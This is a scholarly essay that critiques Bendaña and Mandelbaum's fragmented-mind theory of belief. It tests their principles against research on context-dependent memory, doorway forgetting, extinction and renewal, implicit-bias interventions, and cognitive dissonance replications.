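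After Ana becomes a regular at Bar Bert, she hears there that warblers pass through New York in May. This belief goes into the BAR BERT fragment too. If she wants to see more warblers, she may also copy it into a new fragment headed WARBLER, since headings needn't be places. If she is too distracted at the time, she doesn't make a copy.

The remaining principles are fallbacks. When Ana sees a warbler and has no WARBLER fragment to use, the Secondary Property Principle lets her use another conspicuous feature of the scene, so she might store what she learns under TREE because the bird is sitting in one. If no such feature stands out, the Recency Principle favours a fragment that was active very recently. If all else fails, the Size Principle favours the largest fragment, meaning the one with the most links between its beliefs.

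Bendaña and Mandelbaum also suggest that the mind may follow a principle called "let sleeping dogs lie", which they take from a 1987 essay by Drew McDermott. A fragment stays inactive unless a search targets its heading, and the search stops once it finds that heading. The principle is meant to explain how people with contradictory beliefs can still act sensibly. If Ana's search for the pharmacy's closing time stops at one fragment, it won't open another that contains a different time.

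### Storing and answering

Someone who follows these principles stores new information roughly as follows:

1. If the place is new, open a fragment with the concept of that place as its heading, and put the information there.
2. If the place is familiar, put the information in the fragment that the place has activated.
3. If the information is important and attention is free, copy it into a fragment for its subject.
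4. If neither the place nor the subject provides a fragment, use one for some other conspicuous thing.
5. Failing that, use a fragment that was active very recently.
6. Failing that, use the largest fragment.

It isn't clear when anyone would reach the fourth step. Every familiar place was once new, so Ana should have opened a fragment for it on her first visit, and the second step should always succeed. Yet Bendaña and Mandelbaum introduce the Secondary Property Principle with a case in which someone sees warblers in a familiar environment. Perhaps the subject sometimes takes priority over the place, or perhaps a familiar place can fail to activate its own fragment, but they don't say which.

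They describe the search for an answer in more detail, with the example of a person who is looking at birds and wonders when warblers pass through New York:

1. Search the contents of the fragment that is already active, which will usually be the one for the place.
2. Look for a fragment that has the subject of the question as its heading.
3. Look for a fragment that has as its heading something else the person has noticed, or another concept in the question. If there are several, choose the one that was active most recently.
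4. Open the largest fragment.

The person moves to the next step if the search hasn't succeeded, which could mean either that she found no fragment with the right heading or that she found one that didn't contain the answer. Under the sleeping-dogs rule, only a missing heading seems to count as failure, since the search stops as soon as a heading matches. But in the first step, the person moves on after failing to find the answer inside a fragment. The fourth step also conflicts with the rule, since the person opens a fragment without looking for its heading.

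### An example with four fragments

Suppose Ana has only these four fragments. She was deep in conversation when she heard about the warblers, so she never made a fragment for them. What she knows from Cafe Cat, another coffee shop, came from a friend she met there.

| Heading | Contents |
|---|---|
| BAR BERT | Cowards are pusillanimous. "Pusillanimous" is a pretentious synonym. Warblers pass through New York in May. Bar Bert puts its tables outside in May. |
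| CAFE CAT | Bar Bert has a new owner. Bar Bert closes on Mondays. |
| PARK | The park gates close at dusk. |
| TREE | Oaks keep their leaves late. |

Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't say what counts as a link between beliefs. If we count two beliefs in the same fragment as linked when they share a concept, BAR BERT has two links (one through "pusillanimous" and one through May), CAFE CAT has one, and the others have none.

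Ana is in the park, sees a small yellow bird in an oak, and wonders when warblers pass through New York. Her active fragment, PARK, doesn't contain the answer, and she has no fragment for warblers or New York. She has noticed the tree, so she opens TREE and finds only the belief about oaks. If the search ends when she finds a heading, she gives up there, although she has known the answer since her evening at Bar Bert. If the search continues until she finds an answer, she opens her largest fragment, BAR BERT, and remembers that the warblers come in May.

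On the second reading, she is right only because of the sizes of her fragments. If her friend at Cafe Cat had told her one more thing about Bar Bert, CAFE CAT would have had three links and she would have opened that fragment instead. She would have avoided this problem if she had been in Bar Bert, where the right fragment would have been active from the start, or if she had cared enough about warblers to make the copy.

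Now her brother calls to ask whether Bar Bert is open on Mondays. PARK doesn't help, so Ana opens BAR BERT, which has exactly the right heading. She finds one belief about the cafe's tables and nothing about Mondays, and the sleeping-dogs rule ends her search. She tells her brother she doesn't know. CAFE CAT has twice as many beliefs about Bar Bert, including the one he needs, but its heading names a different cafe. Bendaña and Mandelbaum accept this sort of result. They expect a mention of Bar Bert to open BAR BERT, other things being equal, even if CAFE CAT contains more about the cafe.

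This rule seems wrong about a lot of everyday conversation. When we ask people about a restaurant, they usually tell us what they have heard about it, wherever they heard it. An experimenter could test the rule by teaching people some facts about a room while they are in it, and other, equally memorable facts about it while they are in a second room. Later, in a third place, she would name the first room and ask what they know about it. If they recalled both sets of facts equally often and equally quickly, without first thinking of the second room, that would count against the rule. The facts would have to be trivial, because people might copy important ones into a fragment with a better heading.

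The single-store account predicts that the name "Bar Bert" should be a good cue for Ana's belief that the cafe closes on Mondays, because the belief is about Bar Bert. That result would count against the rule. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether someone can find a belief by its content.

### Headed records

The idea of searching only headings comes from research on memory. Morton, Hammersley and Bekerian (1985), in *Headed records*, begin with a conversation in which two of them discussed a man's research. They could recall where he worked, where he lived, his wife's name and when he had last given a talk at their institute, but not his own name. This is surprising if memory is a network of associated concepts, because any one of these facts should lead to all the others.

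On their theory, people can search only the headings of records and can recall only what is in the records below them. If the man's name was in a heading but not in the record below it, the researchers could have recalled everything in the record and still not known his name. They eventually found the name by using his wife's name as a cue, which they explain by saying that his name was also in a different record.

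On this model, a person who wants to remember something forms a description of it from the question, her surroundings and her current goals. She compares the description with all the headings at once and retrieves one record, the newest if several headings match. She then checks whether the record contains what she needs. If it doesn't, she can form a new description and search again.

The last step would remove the ambiguity in Bendaña and Mandelbaum's routine, because a matching heading would end only one round of the search. Ana would find nothing about Mondays under BAR BERT, ask herself who has talked to her about the place lately, and get to CAFE CAT by way of her friend. The theory would then predict that she is slow to answer her brother, which is more plausible than predicting that she fails to. But the sleeping-dogs rule is supposed to keep contradictory beliefs from becoming active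 together, and it would do this less well if people kept opening fragments until they were satisfied.

Headed records also differ from fragments in two ways. Morton and colleagues hold that people never alter or delete a record. If Ana learns that a friend has moved, she makes a new record with the new address, and the old record stays as it was. The headings of records also contain much more than a concept of a place. A heading can include the room, the person's mood, whether she was drunk, and a more or less literal copy of what she saw or heard.

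Some of the evidence from Morton and colleagues suggests that records aren't kept apart by place. They describe a study in which 48 people learned a computer system with eight editing commands, each of which required the reference number of the message to be edited. This was normally the number at the bottom of the screen. After an editing mistake it was a different number, but 44 people still typed the one at the bottom. Eleven of them never repeated the error. Of the other 33, 28 stopped making it with the command on which they had first gone wrong but made it again with other commands. Morton and colleagues conclude that people had a separate record for each command and had to correct each record individually.

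A theory on which headings are mainly places doesn't predict this result, because people used all eight commands on the same system. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that each command had become a separate heading. A defender of the single store could say that people had never formed a general belief about the numbers but had learned eight separate rules, so correcting one would leave the other seven unchanged in any kind of store.

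### Recall in a different place

Bendaña and Mandelbaum support the Headings Principle with the finding that people recall information better in the context where they learned it. They cite a 1970 paper by Thomson and Tulving, but the context in that research was another word, not a place. Morton and colleagues describe a well-known later example from the same two psychologists. People who had studied the pair TRAIN and BLACK often failed to recognise BLACK alone or beside WHITE, yet could recall it when they saw TRAIN. Evidently a cue works well if it was present when the person learned the word, even if another cue is much closer in meaning. This fits a search by headings, with TRAIN as the heading, but gives no reason to think that headings are places.

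In the best-known study of how place affects memory, Godden and Baddeley had divers learn lists of words either on a beach or under about 15 feet of water. Morton and colleagues report that recall was 30 per cent lower when the divers had to remember the words in the other environment. Smith and Vela's 2001 meta-analysis of many experiments on rooms and other surroundings also found a reliable effect of place. Even so, people remember a good deal of what they learned somewhere else.

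The effect disappeared when Godden and Baddeley gave people a recognition test instead of a recall test. Smith, Glenberg and Bjork found the same contrast in 1978 when they moved people between rooms. This is hard to explain on Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory. Suppose a diver on the beach sees the word "lamp" and has to say whether it was on the list she learned underwater. Her beach fragment doesn't contain the list, and she is unlikely to have a fragment for lamps, so she should do as badly as if she had to recall the word unaided. She could use the experimenter's mention of the list to open the underwater fragment, but she could do this in a recall test too.

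Morton and colleagues don't have this problem, because their headings include a copy of the word. When the word appears again, it matches the heading directly, so the surroundings make no difference. The single-store account explains this equally simply, since the word is such a good cue for the memory that the beach or the sea can add very little.

### Forgetting at doorways

*Walking through doorways causes forgetting* (Radvansky and Copeland, 2006) tested people's memory as they moved through a series of virtual rooms. At each table, they put down the coloured shape they were carrying and picked up another. From time to time, either halfway across a large room or just after entering a new one, they saw the name of a shape, such as "red cube", and had to say whether it was the one they were carrying or the one they had just put down. They made more mistakes after entering a new room, even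 though the distance was the same in both cases.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain this by saying that entering the new room opens a new fragment and the old fragment becomes inactive. If so, people should have equal trouble remembering the shape they are carrying and the one they have put down, since they picked up one and put down the other in the old room. But Radvansky and Copeland found that changing rooms had a larger effect on memory for the shape people were carrying than for the one they had put down.

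A follow-up paper, also called *Walking through doorways causes forgetting* (Radvansky, Krawietz and Tamplin, 2011), repeated the experiment with 55 people and smaller screens. When shown the name of a shape they were carrying or had just put down, people wrongly rejected it 12 per cent of the time after crossing a room and 19 per cent after entering a new one. In a version with 60 people, who carried boxes of blocks between real rooms, the figures were 23 and 28 per cent. So people in a new room could still recognise most of what they had seen in the old one. Bendaña and Mandelbaum need to explain how people could do this if the fragment containing the information had closed.

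A third experiment, with 48 people, tested whether going back to the first room would help. The Headings Principle implies that it should, because the first room would reopen its own fragment. These are the error rates for the same kind of question:

| Where people were when they answered | Errors |
|---|---|
| Still in the first room | 11% |
| In a second room | 14% |
| Back in the first room, after entering a second | 16% |
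| In a third room | 20% |

Radvansky and colleagues conclude that returning to the original room doesn't improve memory, and they confidently reject explanations that appeal to context. That seems too strong. The people who returned had gone through two doorways and walked further than those who stopped in the second room. The fairer comparison is with people who went on to a third room, because they had also gone through two doorways and walked a similar distance. They made more mistakes than the people who returned. But the people who returned did significantly worse than people who had never left, and a fragment simply reopening wouldn't explain that.

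Radvansky and colleagues explain the results by interference. People form a mental model of what is happening in each room, and when they carry a red cube into a second room, the cube is in two models. When they then see the words "red cube", the models compete, although both support the same answer. More rooms create more competition, which would explain why people did worse in a third room than after returning to the first. It would also explain why changing rooms affected memory for the shape people were carrying more than for the one they left behind. Bendaña and Mandelbaum would have difficulty adopting this explanation, because they expect extra copies of information to make it available in more contexts, not harder to retrieve.

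Later experiments cast doubt on how general the effect is. *Doorways do not always cause forgetting* (McFadyen, Nolan and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, using virtual reality, videos and a real hallway, that found no significant effect of doorways on forgetting. In the first, 29 people moved through virtual rooms that all looked the same. They recognised the object they were carrying 95.5 per cent of the time after going through a door and 94.8 per cent of the time when they stayed in the room. Scores this high leave little room for a difference, but the worse performers showed none either, though there were only 14 of them.

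In the second experiment, 45 people had to count backwards while they moved. They still recognised the real objects about as well after a doorway as without one. But they accepted a false description that combined the colour of one object with the shape of the other 37.9 per cent of the time after a doorway, compared with 30.1 per cent without one.

Scimex's *Unlocking the mysteries of the 'doorway effect'* quotes one of the researchers, Oliver Baumann, who thinks a change of environment causes the forgetting, not the doorway itself. Taking the lift between two floors of a department store may have no effect on a shopper's memory, while going from the shop to the car park might. This is compatible with the Environmental Principle only if a new room that looks like the last one doesn't count as a new environment. Bendaña and Mandelbaum would then have to give up their suggestion that each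 new room opens a fragment, and say how different two rooms must be to count as different environments.

### Two lists in one room

Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence for the Environmental Principle is a 2008 study by Hupbach and colleagues. People memorised twenty everyday objects, such as a tennis ball and a stapler, presented in a blue basket. Later they learned a second set of unrelated objects, presented on a table. Before learning the second set, one group went back to the original room and said what they remembered about the first task. The others had no reminder and learned the second set in a different room with a different experimenter. Afterwards everyone tried to write down the objects from both sets, sorted by the day they had learned them.

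When people in the reminder group tried to recall the first list, they included many objects from the second, but not the other way around. The other group mixed up the lists much less, and equally in both directions. Hupbach and colleagues concluded that the reminder's effect depended on being back in the original room.

According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, people opened a fragment for the first list, and the reminder reactivated it, so objects from the second list went into it too. People without a reminder were in a new room and opened a new fragment for the second list. This asymmetry is hard to explain with the Web, since a single store that updates as a whole gives no reason for the lists to mix in only one direction.

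A theory with one store can produce the asymmetry if it includes context. In 2011 Sederberg and colleagues showed this with the temporal context model, in which people store each item together with a gradually changing mental context. People associate the objects on the first list with that list's context, A. The reminder brings A back to mind, so they associate the objects on the second list with both A and the second list's own context, B. When they later recall the first list, they use A as a cue and get objects from both lists. When they recall the second, they use B and get only objects from that list, because they never associated the first list with B.

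The fragment explanation has a gap that the temporal context model doesn't. If people stored the second list's objects only in the first list's fragment, trying to recall the second list should open that fragment and bring up objects from the first list too, but people didn't make this mistake. Bendaña and Mandelbaum therefore need a second fragment that contains only the second list. The room can't have opened it, since the reminder group was back in a familiar room. They could say that the new day or the table opened it while the first fragment was still active, and that people put a copy of each object from the second list in both. This would predict the same pattern of mistakes as the temporal context model, with two fragments in place of its two contexts.

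## Copies of one belief and resistance to change

If Redundancy is right, Ana can revise the copy of a belief in her office fragment and keep the copy in her kitchen fragment. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think conditioning experiments provide cases in which someone loses a belief in one place but keeps the same belief in another. Such cases would be better evidence of this than Ana saying different things in different places, which isn't enough because she could do that with two different beliefs.

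### Learned responses that come back

These experiments concern extinction, in which an animal or a person gradually stops responding to a signal that no longer predicts anything. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe an effect that psychologists call ABA renewal, where the letters stand for places:

1. In room A, an experimenter rings a bell before feeding a dog, until the dog salivates at the sound of the bell.
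2. In room B, the experimenter rings the bell many times without feeding the dog, and the dog gradually stops salivating.
3. The experimenter takes the dog back to room A and rings the bell. The dog salivates again, although it has had no further training with food.

Researchers have found renewal in almost every kind of conditioning where they have looked for it, and in people as well as dogs. In a 2001 study of rats, it appeared even after 160 extinction trials. In a related effect, spontaneous recovery, the response returns without a change of room or further training if enough time passes after extinction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum treat the passage of time as another change of context.

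They explain renewal by saying that the dog stored its first lesson in a fragment for room A. This fragment was inactive while the dog was in room B, so extinction left it unchanged, and it became active again when the dog returned to room A. They accept describing what the dog learned as either an association or a belief that food follows the bell.

The dog must salivate in room B at first, or there would be no response to extinguish, and this complicates the explanation. In *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning*, a 2016 study that Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite, people predicted whether a cue would be followed by stomach trouble. Their predictions of stomach trouble fell over five blocks of trials in context B, so they too must have applied their earlier learning there at first.

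If a new, empty fragment opens in room B, it can't by itself explain the dog's first response there. The fragment for room A might still be active, but then extinction should change that fragment, and the response shouldn't return. The other possibility is that the dog copies the association into the fragment for room B, and extinction removes only the copy. So Bendaña and Mandelbaum do seem to need a duplicate. But under their copying rule, a person copies important information into a fragment for its subject. That doesn't explain why a dog would copy what it knows about a bell into a fragment for a room it has just entered.

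Bendaña and Mandelbaum also say it is unclear how the Web could account for renewal. A defender of the Web could reply that the dog learns that food follows the bell in room A but not in room B. One consistent store can hold both facts without duplicates, and a dog that knew both would behave as the real dog does. Spontaneous recovery is harder for the Web to explain, because the dog is in the same room throughout, though a long gap might give it some reason to expect that things have changed.

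### A second memory instead of a second copy

Most researchers now think that extinction does not erase the original association, contrary to an older theory of conditioning, the Rescorla-Wagner model. As *The computational nature of memory modification* explains, this is because the response can return in several ways. Besides renewal and spontaneous recovery, there is reinstatement, in which the experimenter presents the food or shock alone and the animal starts responding to the signal again.

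In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021), the psychologist Mark Bouton says that extinction leaves the original learning in place and adds inhibition specific to the context. On his account, the dog in room B still remembers that food follows the bell, but a newer memory suppresses the response. When the dog goes back to room A, the newer memory has much less effect.

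This account doesn't require a duplicate, since the two memories have different contents. It can also explain the dog's first response in room B, because the dog can use the original memory in both rooms. If a later time counts as a different context, it explains spontaneous recovery too.

Bouton's account and Bendaña and Mandelbaum's predict different results when learning and extinction happen in the same place. In the design psychologists call AAB, the dog learns about the bell in room A, the experimenter extinguishes the response there, and the test is in room B. On Bouton's account, the response should return in room B, because the inhibition belongs to room A. If renewal instead depends on an untouched copy, it is hard to see why the response should return, since extinction took place in the fragment that contained the association.

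*The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal*, a 2025 experiment, used this design with undergraduates. Students tested in the new context responded more than those tested in the original one. A reminder reduced this effect if it had been present on every extinction trial, but not if it had been present on 75 per cent of them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that extinction, because it came later than learning, was stored in a second fragment for the same context. They would then have to explain why a new context activates the older fragment, when their Recency Principle favours recently active ones.

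Copies of a belief have a similar problem explaining the 2016 study of stomach trouble. After people had stopped predicting stomach trouble in context B, the experimenters tested them in B and in a third context, C. In one of the two groups, people predicted it more in C than in B. An untouched copy of the belief could be in the fragment for the first context, but nothing about C would lead people to open that fragment.

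Some other predictions fit both accounts. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes a model in which spontaneous recovery happens because the inhibition from the extinction context decays. If so, a delay should bring back less of the response when the test takes place outside that context. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could predict this too, because someone who has left the place where extinction happened has already left its fragment, so the passage of time should make less difference.

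A better experiment would try to damage the original memory. Some treatments try to do this by reminding people of what they learned and then interfering with the memory while it is open to change. According to *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans*, researchers can test for this damage using renewal, the return of a memory after a change of context. Renewal occurs after ordinary extinction but not after successful interference.

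Suppose an experimenter teaches people the same association in three different rooms, then, in one of those rooms, reminds them of it and damages the memory. People with a single memory should lose the association in all three rooms, while people with a copy for each room should keep it in the other two. A single memory with a separate part for each room could also explain the second result, if the treatment damaged only one part. But if each part can produce the response without the others, such a memory is hard to distinguish from three copies.

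The choice between these accounts also matters for exposure therapy, which *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* (2025) mentions. In this therapy, a person afraid of spiders repeatedly faces them until the fear diminishes. Suppose she becomes calm in the clinic but is afraid again in her cellar. Bendaña and Mandelbaum would say that she has an old copy of the fear that the therapy never reached, whereas Bouton would say that she doesn't retrieve in the cellar what she learned in therapy.

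### Racial bias after a few days

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also use Redundancy to explain why people's implicit biases return after experimenters have reduced them. An implicit bias is a tendency to associate a group with good or bad qualities that shows in quick responses, whatever the person says about the group. If someone has copies of such an association in many fragments, an experiment changes only the copy in the fragment that is active at the time. A later test may activate a fragment with an unchanged copy.

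Their main evidence comes from *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai, Skinner and colleagues, 2016), which reports two studies of students who did not identify as Black, the first with 1,021 people and the second with 5,295. The students took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort faces and words. People who sort faster when white faces share a key with good words and Black faces share one with bad words get a score that indicates a preference for white people.

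Some of the students only took the tests, while the rest also took part in one of nine interventions. In one, they imagined that a white man attacked them and a young Black man rescued them. In another, they played a simulated game of dodgeball with helpful Black teammates against white opponents who cheated. They took the test again right afterwards, and once more after an average of 3.28 days in the first study and 1.90 days in the second.

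The table gives the effects across both studies as differences from the control group, in standard deviations. The last column shows whether the students also got instructions on what to think or do during the test that followed the intervention.

| Intervention | Effect at once | Effect at follow-up | Instructions for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faking the test | 1.03 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Imagining an attack and a rescue | 0.52 | 0.07 | Yes |
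| Planning to think "good" at each Black face | 0.44 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Practising with admired Black people and infamous white people | 0.40 | 0.04 | None mentioned |
| Dodgeball | 0.39 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Imagining friends and enemies after a nuclear war | 0.32 | −0.02 | Yes |
| Reading and writing in favour of multiculturalism | 0.29 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Pressing a key when a Black face appeared with a good word | 0.26 | 0.09 | None mentioned |
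| Seeing Black faces with good words and white faces with bad ones | 0.15 | 0.01 | None mentioned |

All nine interventions worked at first, but Lai and colleagues conclude that none worked after the delay. The plan to think "good" came closest to lasting, with a small effect in the second study that they regard as a probable false positive.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect this pattern, but it appears just as clearly in the one sham intervention. Lai and colleagues told students how to cheat on the test, by slowing down when "Black" and "bad" shared a key and speeding up when "white" and "bad" did. Presumably this changed none of their associations. The sham had the largest effect of any intervention, and the effect was gone a few days later. So an effect can fade because people stop following an instruction, without any surviving copies of a belief. Most of the other interventions also came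 with instructions for the test, such as to keep the story of the rescue in mind.

If an intervention changed one fragment, its effect should return when people go back to the context where it took place. An experimenter could test this by giving half the students the follow-up test in the original room and the other half the same test elsewhere. Lai and colleagues didn't make this comparison, and at 13 of the 17 universities in the second study, students did both sessions online. Bouton's account also predicts that the effect would return in the original room, so this result would be evidence that the intervention taught people something, but not that they had copies of the belief.

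Individual students' scores also varied from one session to the next. In the second study, scores before the intervention and at follow-up correlated at only 0.25. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could explain this by saying that the test accessed different fragments on different days. Lai and colleagues suggest that the interventions or their shortened version of the test may have lowered the correlations.

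We should also be careful about the claim that biases recover. Lai and colleagues mention a review of 585 experiments on changing implicit associations, only 22 of which looked for effects beyond a single session. Nine of these found lasting change, seven didn't, and six had mixed results. Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite a 2012 study by Devine and colleagues as an example of bias returning after a short delay, although the study's title, "Long-Term Reduction in Implicit Race Bias," suggests the opposite.

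### How copies could protect a belief

Multiple Resistance implies that the more copies of a belief a person has, the harder it is to revise. This could be false even if people do have copies of their beliefs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't give a formula for the effect, but a simple example shows how it could work.

Suppose there are n copies of a belief, and each revision reaches one of them at random. A given copy escapes one revision with probability 1 − 1/n. It escapes k revisions with probability

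(1 − 1/n)^k,

which is also the share of copies that we should expect to remain.

| Revisions | Share left of 5 copies | Share left of 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% |

After five revisions, someone who started with 20 copies still has most of them, while someone who started with five has lost about two thirds. If she is equally likely to be in any of the contexts that had a copy, the share of copies she still has is also the chance that she will use the old belief.

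But on Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory, revisions don't reach copies at random, because they normally take place in the active fragment. Suppose Ana has five copies of her belief about where the pharmacy is, and everyone who corrects her does so at the office. The first correction changes the copy active at the office, and she keeps the other four however often her colleagues repeat it. In this case the belief survives mainly because she gets all the evidence in one place.

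Beliefs about oneself, by contrast, can meet contrary evidence in many settings. If Ana's belief that she is reliable is active almost everywhere, she can also find evidence against it almost everywhere. She forgets the tablets at home, misses a deadline at the office and arrives late for choir practice. Suppose there are as many revisions as copies. If each revision changed a copy chosen at random, an average of 33 per cent of five copies would remain unchanged, and 36 per cent of 20, so extra copies would make very little difference. If she noticed each failure in a different fragment and revised the copy there, no unchanged copies would remain.

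Multiple Resistance also doesn't explain how a belief resists evidence within a single fragment. When Ana misses her deadline, her belief that she is reliable conflicts with the evidence in her office fragment. The copies in her other fragments are inactive, so they can't help her explain the evidence away. Multiple Resistance may explain why she still thinks she is reliable when she gets home, but not why she would go on thinking so at the office. Bendaña and Mandelbaum need something else that makes the belief strong in each fragment. They say that the number of copies is only part of what makes core beliefs strong, and that a belief with more copies is connected to more of what the person thinks about. But those connections are spread over many fragments too.

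### Why beliefs about oneself might have the most copies

Bendaña and Mandelbaum introduce core beliefs by contrasting them with beliefs about mathematics. If experts told you about algebras in which 2 + 2 doesn't have to equal 4, you would probably be curious. If ethics experts observed you closely and concluded that you were a very bad person, you would take it much harder. Bendaña and Mandelbaum doubt that any amount of evidence would convince you.

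The comparison isn't quite fair. Someone who accepts that there are unusual algebras can still believe that 2 + 2 = 4 in ordinary arithmetic, so she hasn't given anything up. To compare how firmly she holds the two beliefs, experts would have to tell her that she has been wrong about ordinary sums all her life, and she would probably think they were joking.

Their more detailed argument is based on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes conflict with one another or with their actions. In studies of effort justification, people who go to more trouble to join a group end up liking it more. Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite Aronson and Mills, who found this in 1959 with an embarrassing initiation, and Gerard and Mathewson, who found it in 1966 with electric shocks. The shocks had this effect only when people had to take them to join the group.

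Why should a painful initiation make anyone like a group more? Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe a woman who joins the Marines, and suggest that she reasons unconsciously as follows:

1. I put a lot of effort into joining the Marines.
2. Only an idiot would put a lot of effort into joining the Marines without liking them.
3. I am not an idiot.
4. So I must like the Marines.

The third premise is a core belief. With such a premise, Bendaña and Mandelbaum can hold that dissonance always comes from a logical contradiction. Smoking while believing that it is bad for you involves no contradiction unless you also believe that only an idiot would do it and that you aren't an idiot. Without a rule like this, they say, psychologists could attribute any change of attitude to dissonance.

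The argument from here to copies is roughly this:

1. People show dissonance in decisions of every kind, from choosing an appliance to choosing a spouse.
2. They do so because a core belief conflicts with something else they think.
3. So core beliefs are active in all these situations.
4. In a fragmented mind, a belief can be active everywhere only if there is a copy of it in every fragment, or if it is built into the architecture.
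5. So core beliefs are either in every fragment or built in.

Multiple Resistance implies that people's positive beliefs about themselves will be the hardest to revise, but only if those beliefs are stored in every fragment. Bendaña and Mandelbaum mention in a footnote that the mind might instead work as though its owner were competent, without storing this as a belief. In that case there would be no copies, and something else would have to explain why people find it so hard to think badly of themselves.

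The fourth step also leaves out a possibility that the theory allows. Any concept that matters to a person can be the heading of a fragment, and two fragments can be active together. Ana's belief that she is reliable could be in a single fragment, headed by her concept of herself, that opens whenever she thinks about what she is doing. The belief would then be available at home, at the office and at choir practice, even though she has only one copy of it.

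In a footnote about placebo effects, Porot and Mandelbaum describe the inference in effort justification more simply. People treat effort as a sign of what they like, just as they treat a high price as a sign that a medicine works. The woman who joined the Marines could then infer from her effort that she likes them, without any belief about her own intelligence.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum include that belief because, they say, the normal effect disappears in people with low self-esteem, whether they already had it, as in depression, or an experimenter lowered it. This makes sense if the inference needs the premise that one isn't an idiot. But of the three studies they cite, one has a title about liking and aggression, one about dishonest behaviour and one about self-presentation. None mentions effort or initiations, so these studies may be better evidence about dissonance in general.

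If an experimenter can lower people's opinion of themselves in a single session, that opinion isn't as hard to change as Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest. They could reply that the experimenter changed only the copy in the active fragment, and that the copies in other fragments survived. But if so, those copies do nothing to protect the one in use.

The missing effect also has a simpler explanation. Most people want to think well of themselves, and perhaps someone with low self-esteem has less to protect. Bendaña and Mandelbaum themselves say that belief change begins with a desire to avoid believing both that one is an idiot and that one isn't. If we include this desire in the explanation, we may not need copies to explain which of the two beliefs people keep.

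One experiment that Porot and Mandelbaum describe suggests that discomfort itself helps to change beliefs. In 1974, Zanna and Cooper gave male students a powdered-milk pill. They told some that it caused stress, others that it caused relaxation and the rest that it had no side effects. The students then wrote essays in favour of banning controversial speakers from campus, an unpopular view among students at the time. Many of those who had been free to refuse came to support a ban. But those who thought the pill caused stress changed their minds as rarely as students who had been given no choice about writing.

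Believing that a pill causes stress doesn't make anyone think he is an idiot. Each student still had all the premises about himself, but he didn't draw the conclusion once he could blame the pill for his unease. If people change their beliefs to relieve discomfort, they will tend to keep whichever belief would hurt more to lose, which for most people is their good opinion of themselves.

An experiment could test whether copies or motivation make a belief resist change. The experimenter would teach people a trivial fact, such as the colour of an invented company's logo, in 20 different rooms, and tell them something flattering about themselves in only one. She would then give them equally good evidence against both. The belief about the logo should be harder to change if copies produce resistance, and the flattering belief should be harder to change if motivation does.

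Someone who has long believed that she is stupid would be another good test. Bendaña and Mandelbaum accept that some people think badly of themselves. If such a belief is active in every context, it should have as many copies as other people's good opinions of themselves, and so be just as hard to change. If resistance to change comes only from the wish to think well of oneself, she should gladly give up the belief when she sees evidence that she is clever.

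Bendaña and Mandelbaum also note that some people think of themselves very differently in different areas of life. Suppose Ana believes that she is competent at work but a hopeless singer. If core beliefs cause effort justification, a difficult training course at work should make her like her job more, but a difficult audition should have a smaller effect on how much she likes the choir.

### The record of dissonance research

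Much of the classic research on dissonance used small groups, and its results may not be reliable. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reported a replication with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. It tested induced compliance, not effort justification. In induced compliance, people argue for something they disagree with, as Zanna and Cooper's students did.

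In most of the laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for increasing their own tuition fees. One group was first told that taking part was completely up to them, and the other was simply told to write. A third group was also free to refuse but wrote about other policies that the university should look into. According to the usual theory, students who choose to write in favour of the increase should come to favour it more than students who are told to, because those who chose can't blame anyone else for what they wrote.

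The students did notice the difference in choice. On a nine-point scale of how free they felt to decline, those with a choice averaged 6.50 and those without one averaged 4.44. But having a choice didn't affect their attitudes. Their average support for the policy, also on a nine-point scale, was 2.60 with a choice and 2.66 without one, a difference of −0.03 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). The 1983 experiment on which Vaidis and colleagues based their study found an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, with only ten people in each group.

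Vaidis and colleagues did find that students who argued for the policy by choice supported it more than students who wrote about something else. Dissonance may explain the difference, and the students without a choice may have felt some too. But people can also persuade themselves by thinking up arguments, and this comparison doesn't show which of the two happened. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis describes the result narrowly, as a failure to replicate the effect of choice on attitude change.

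Even so, the result is a problem for Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who say that core beliefs produce contradictions in every kind of dissonance experiment. If only an idiot would freely argue for higher fees without wanting them, students who chose to write should have changed their minds more than those who were told to. The stress-pill experiment is also less secure, because it depended on the same effect of choice. This weakens the argument from discomfort to motivation, though people may still want to think well of themselves for reasons unrelated to dissonance.

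The replication provides much less evidence about the initiation studies of 1959 and 1966, which need a large replication of their own before anyone can rely on them as evidence about core beliefs. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary written after the 2024 results, discusses research that followed students through fraternity hazing, which is closer to the Marines case than writing an essay is. In *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, another group of researchers plans to reanalyse data from 3,822 of the replication's participants to find out whether the effects depend on how people define themselves.

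## Contradictory beliefs and independent guesses

If people have separate copies of a belief, they can change one copy and keep another, and so end up with beliefs that contradict each other. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that contradictory beliefs are particularly hard to fit into the Web. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People often believe both a claim P and its negation, not-P.
2. If the Web is right, everything a person has stored guides her reasoning and action at once.
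3. Someone who believed both P and not-P would then have to act as though P were true and as though it were false, at the same time.
4. Nobody can do that, yet people with contradictory beliefs manage to act.
5. So only part of what people have stored guides them at any one time.

To illustrate the third step, they ask how you would manage to wash if you believed both that your bathtub was full of snakes and that it wasn't.

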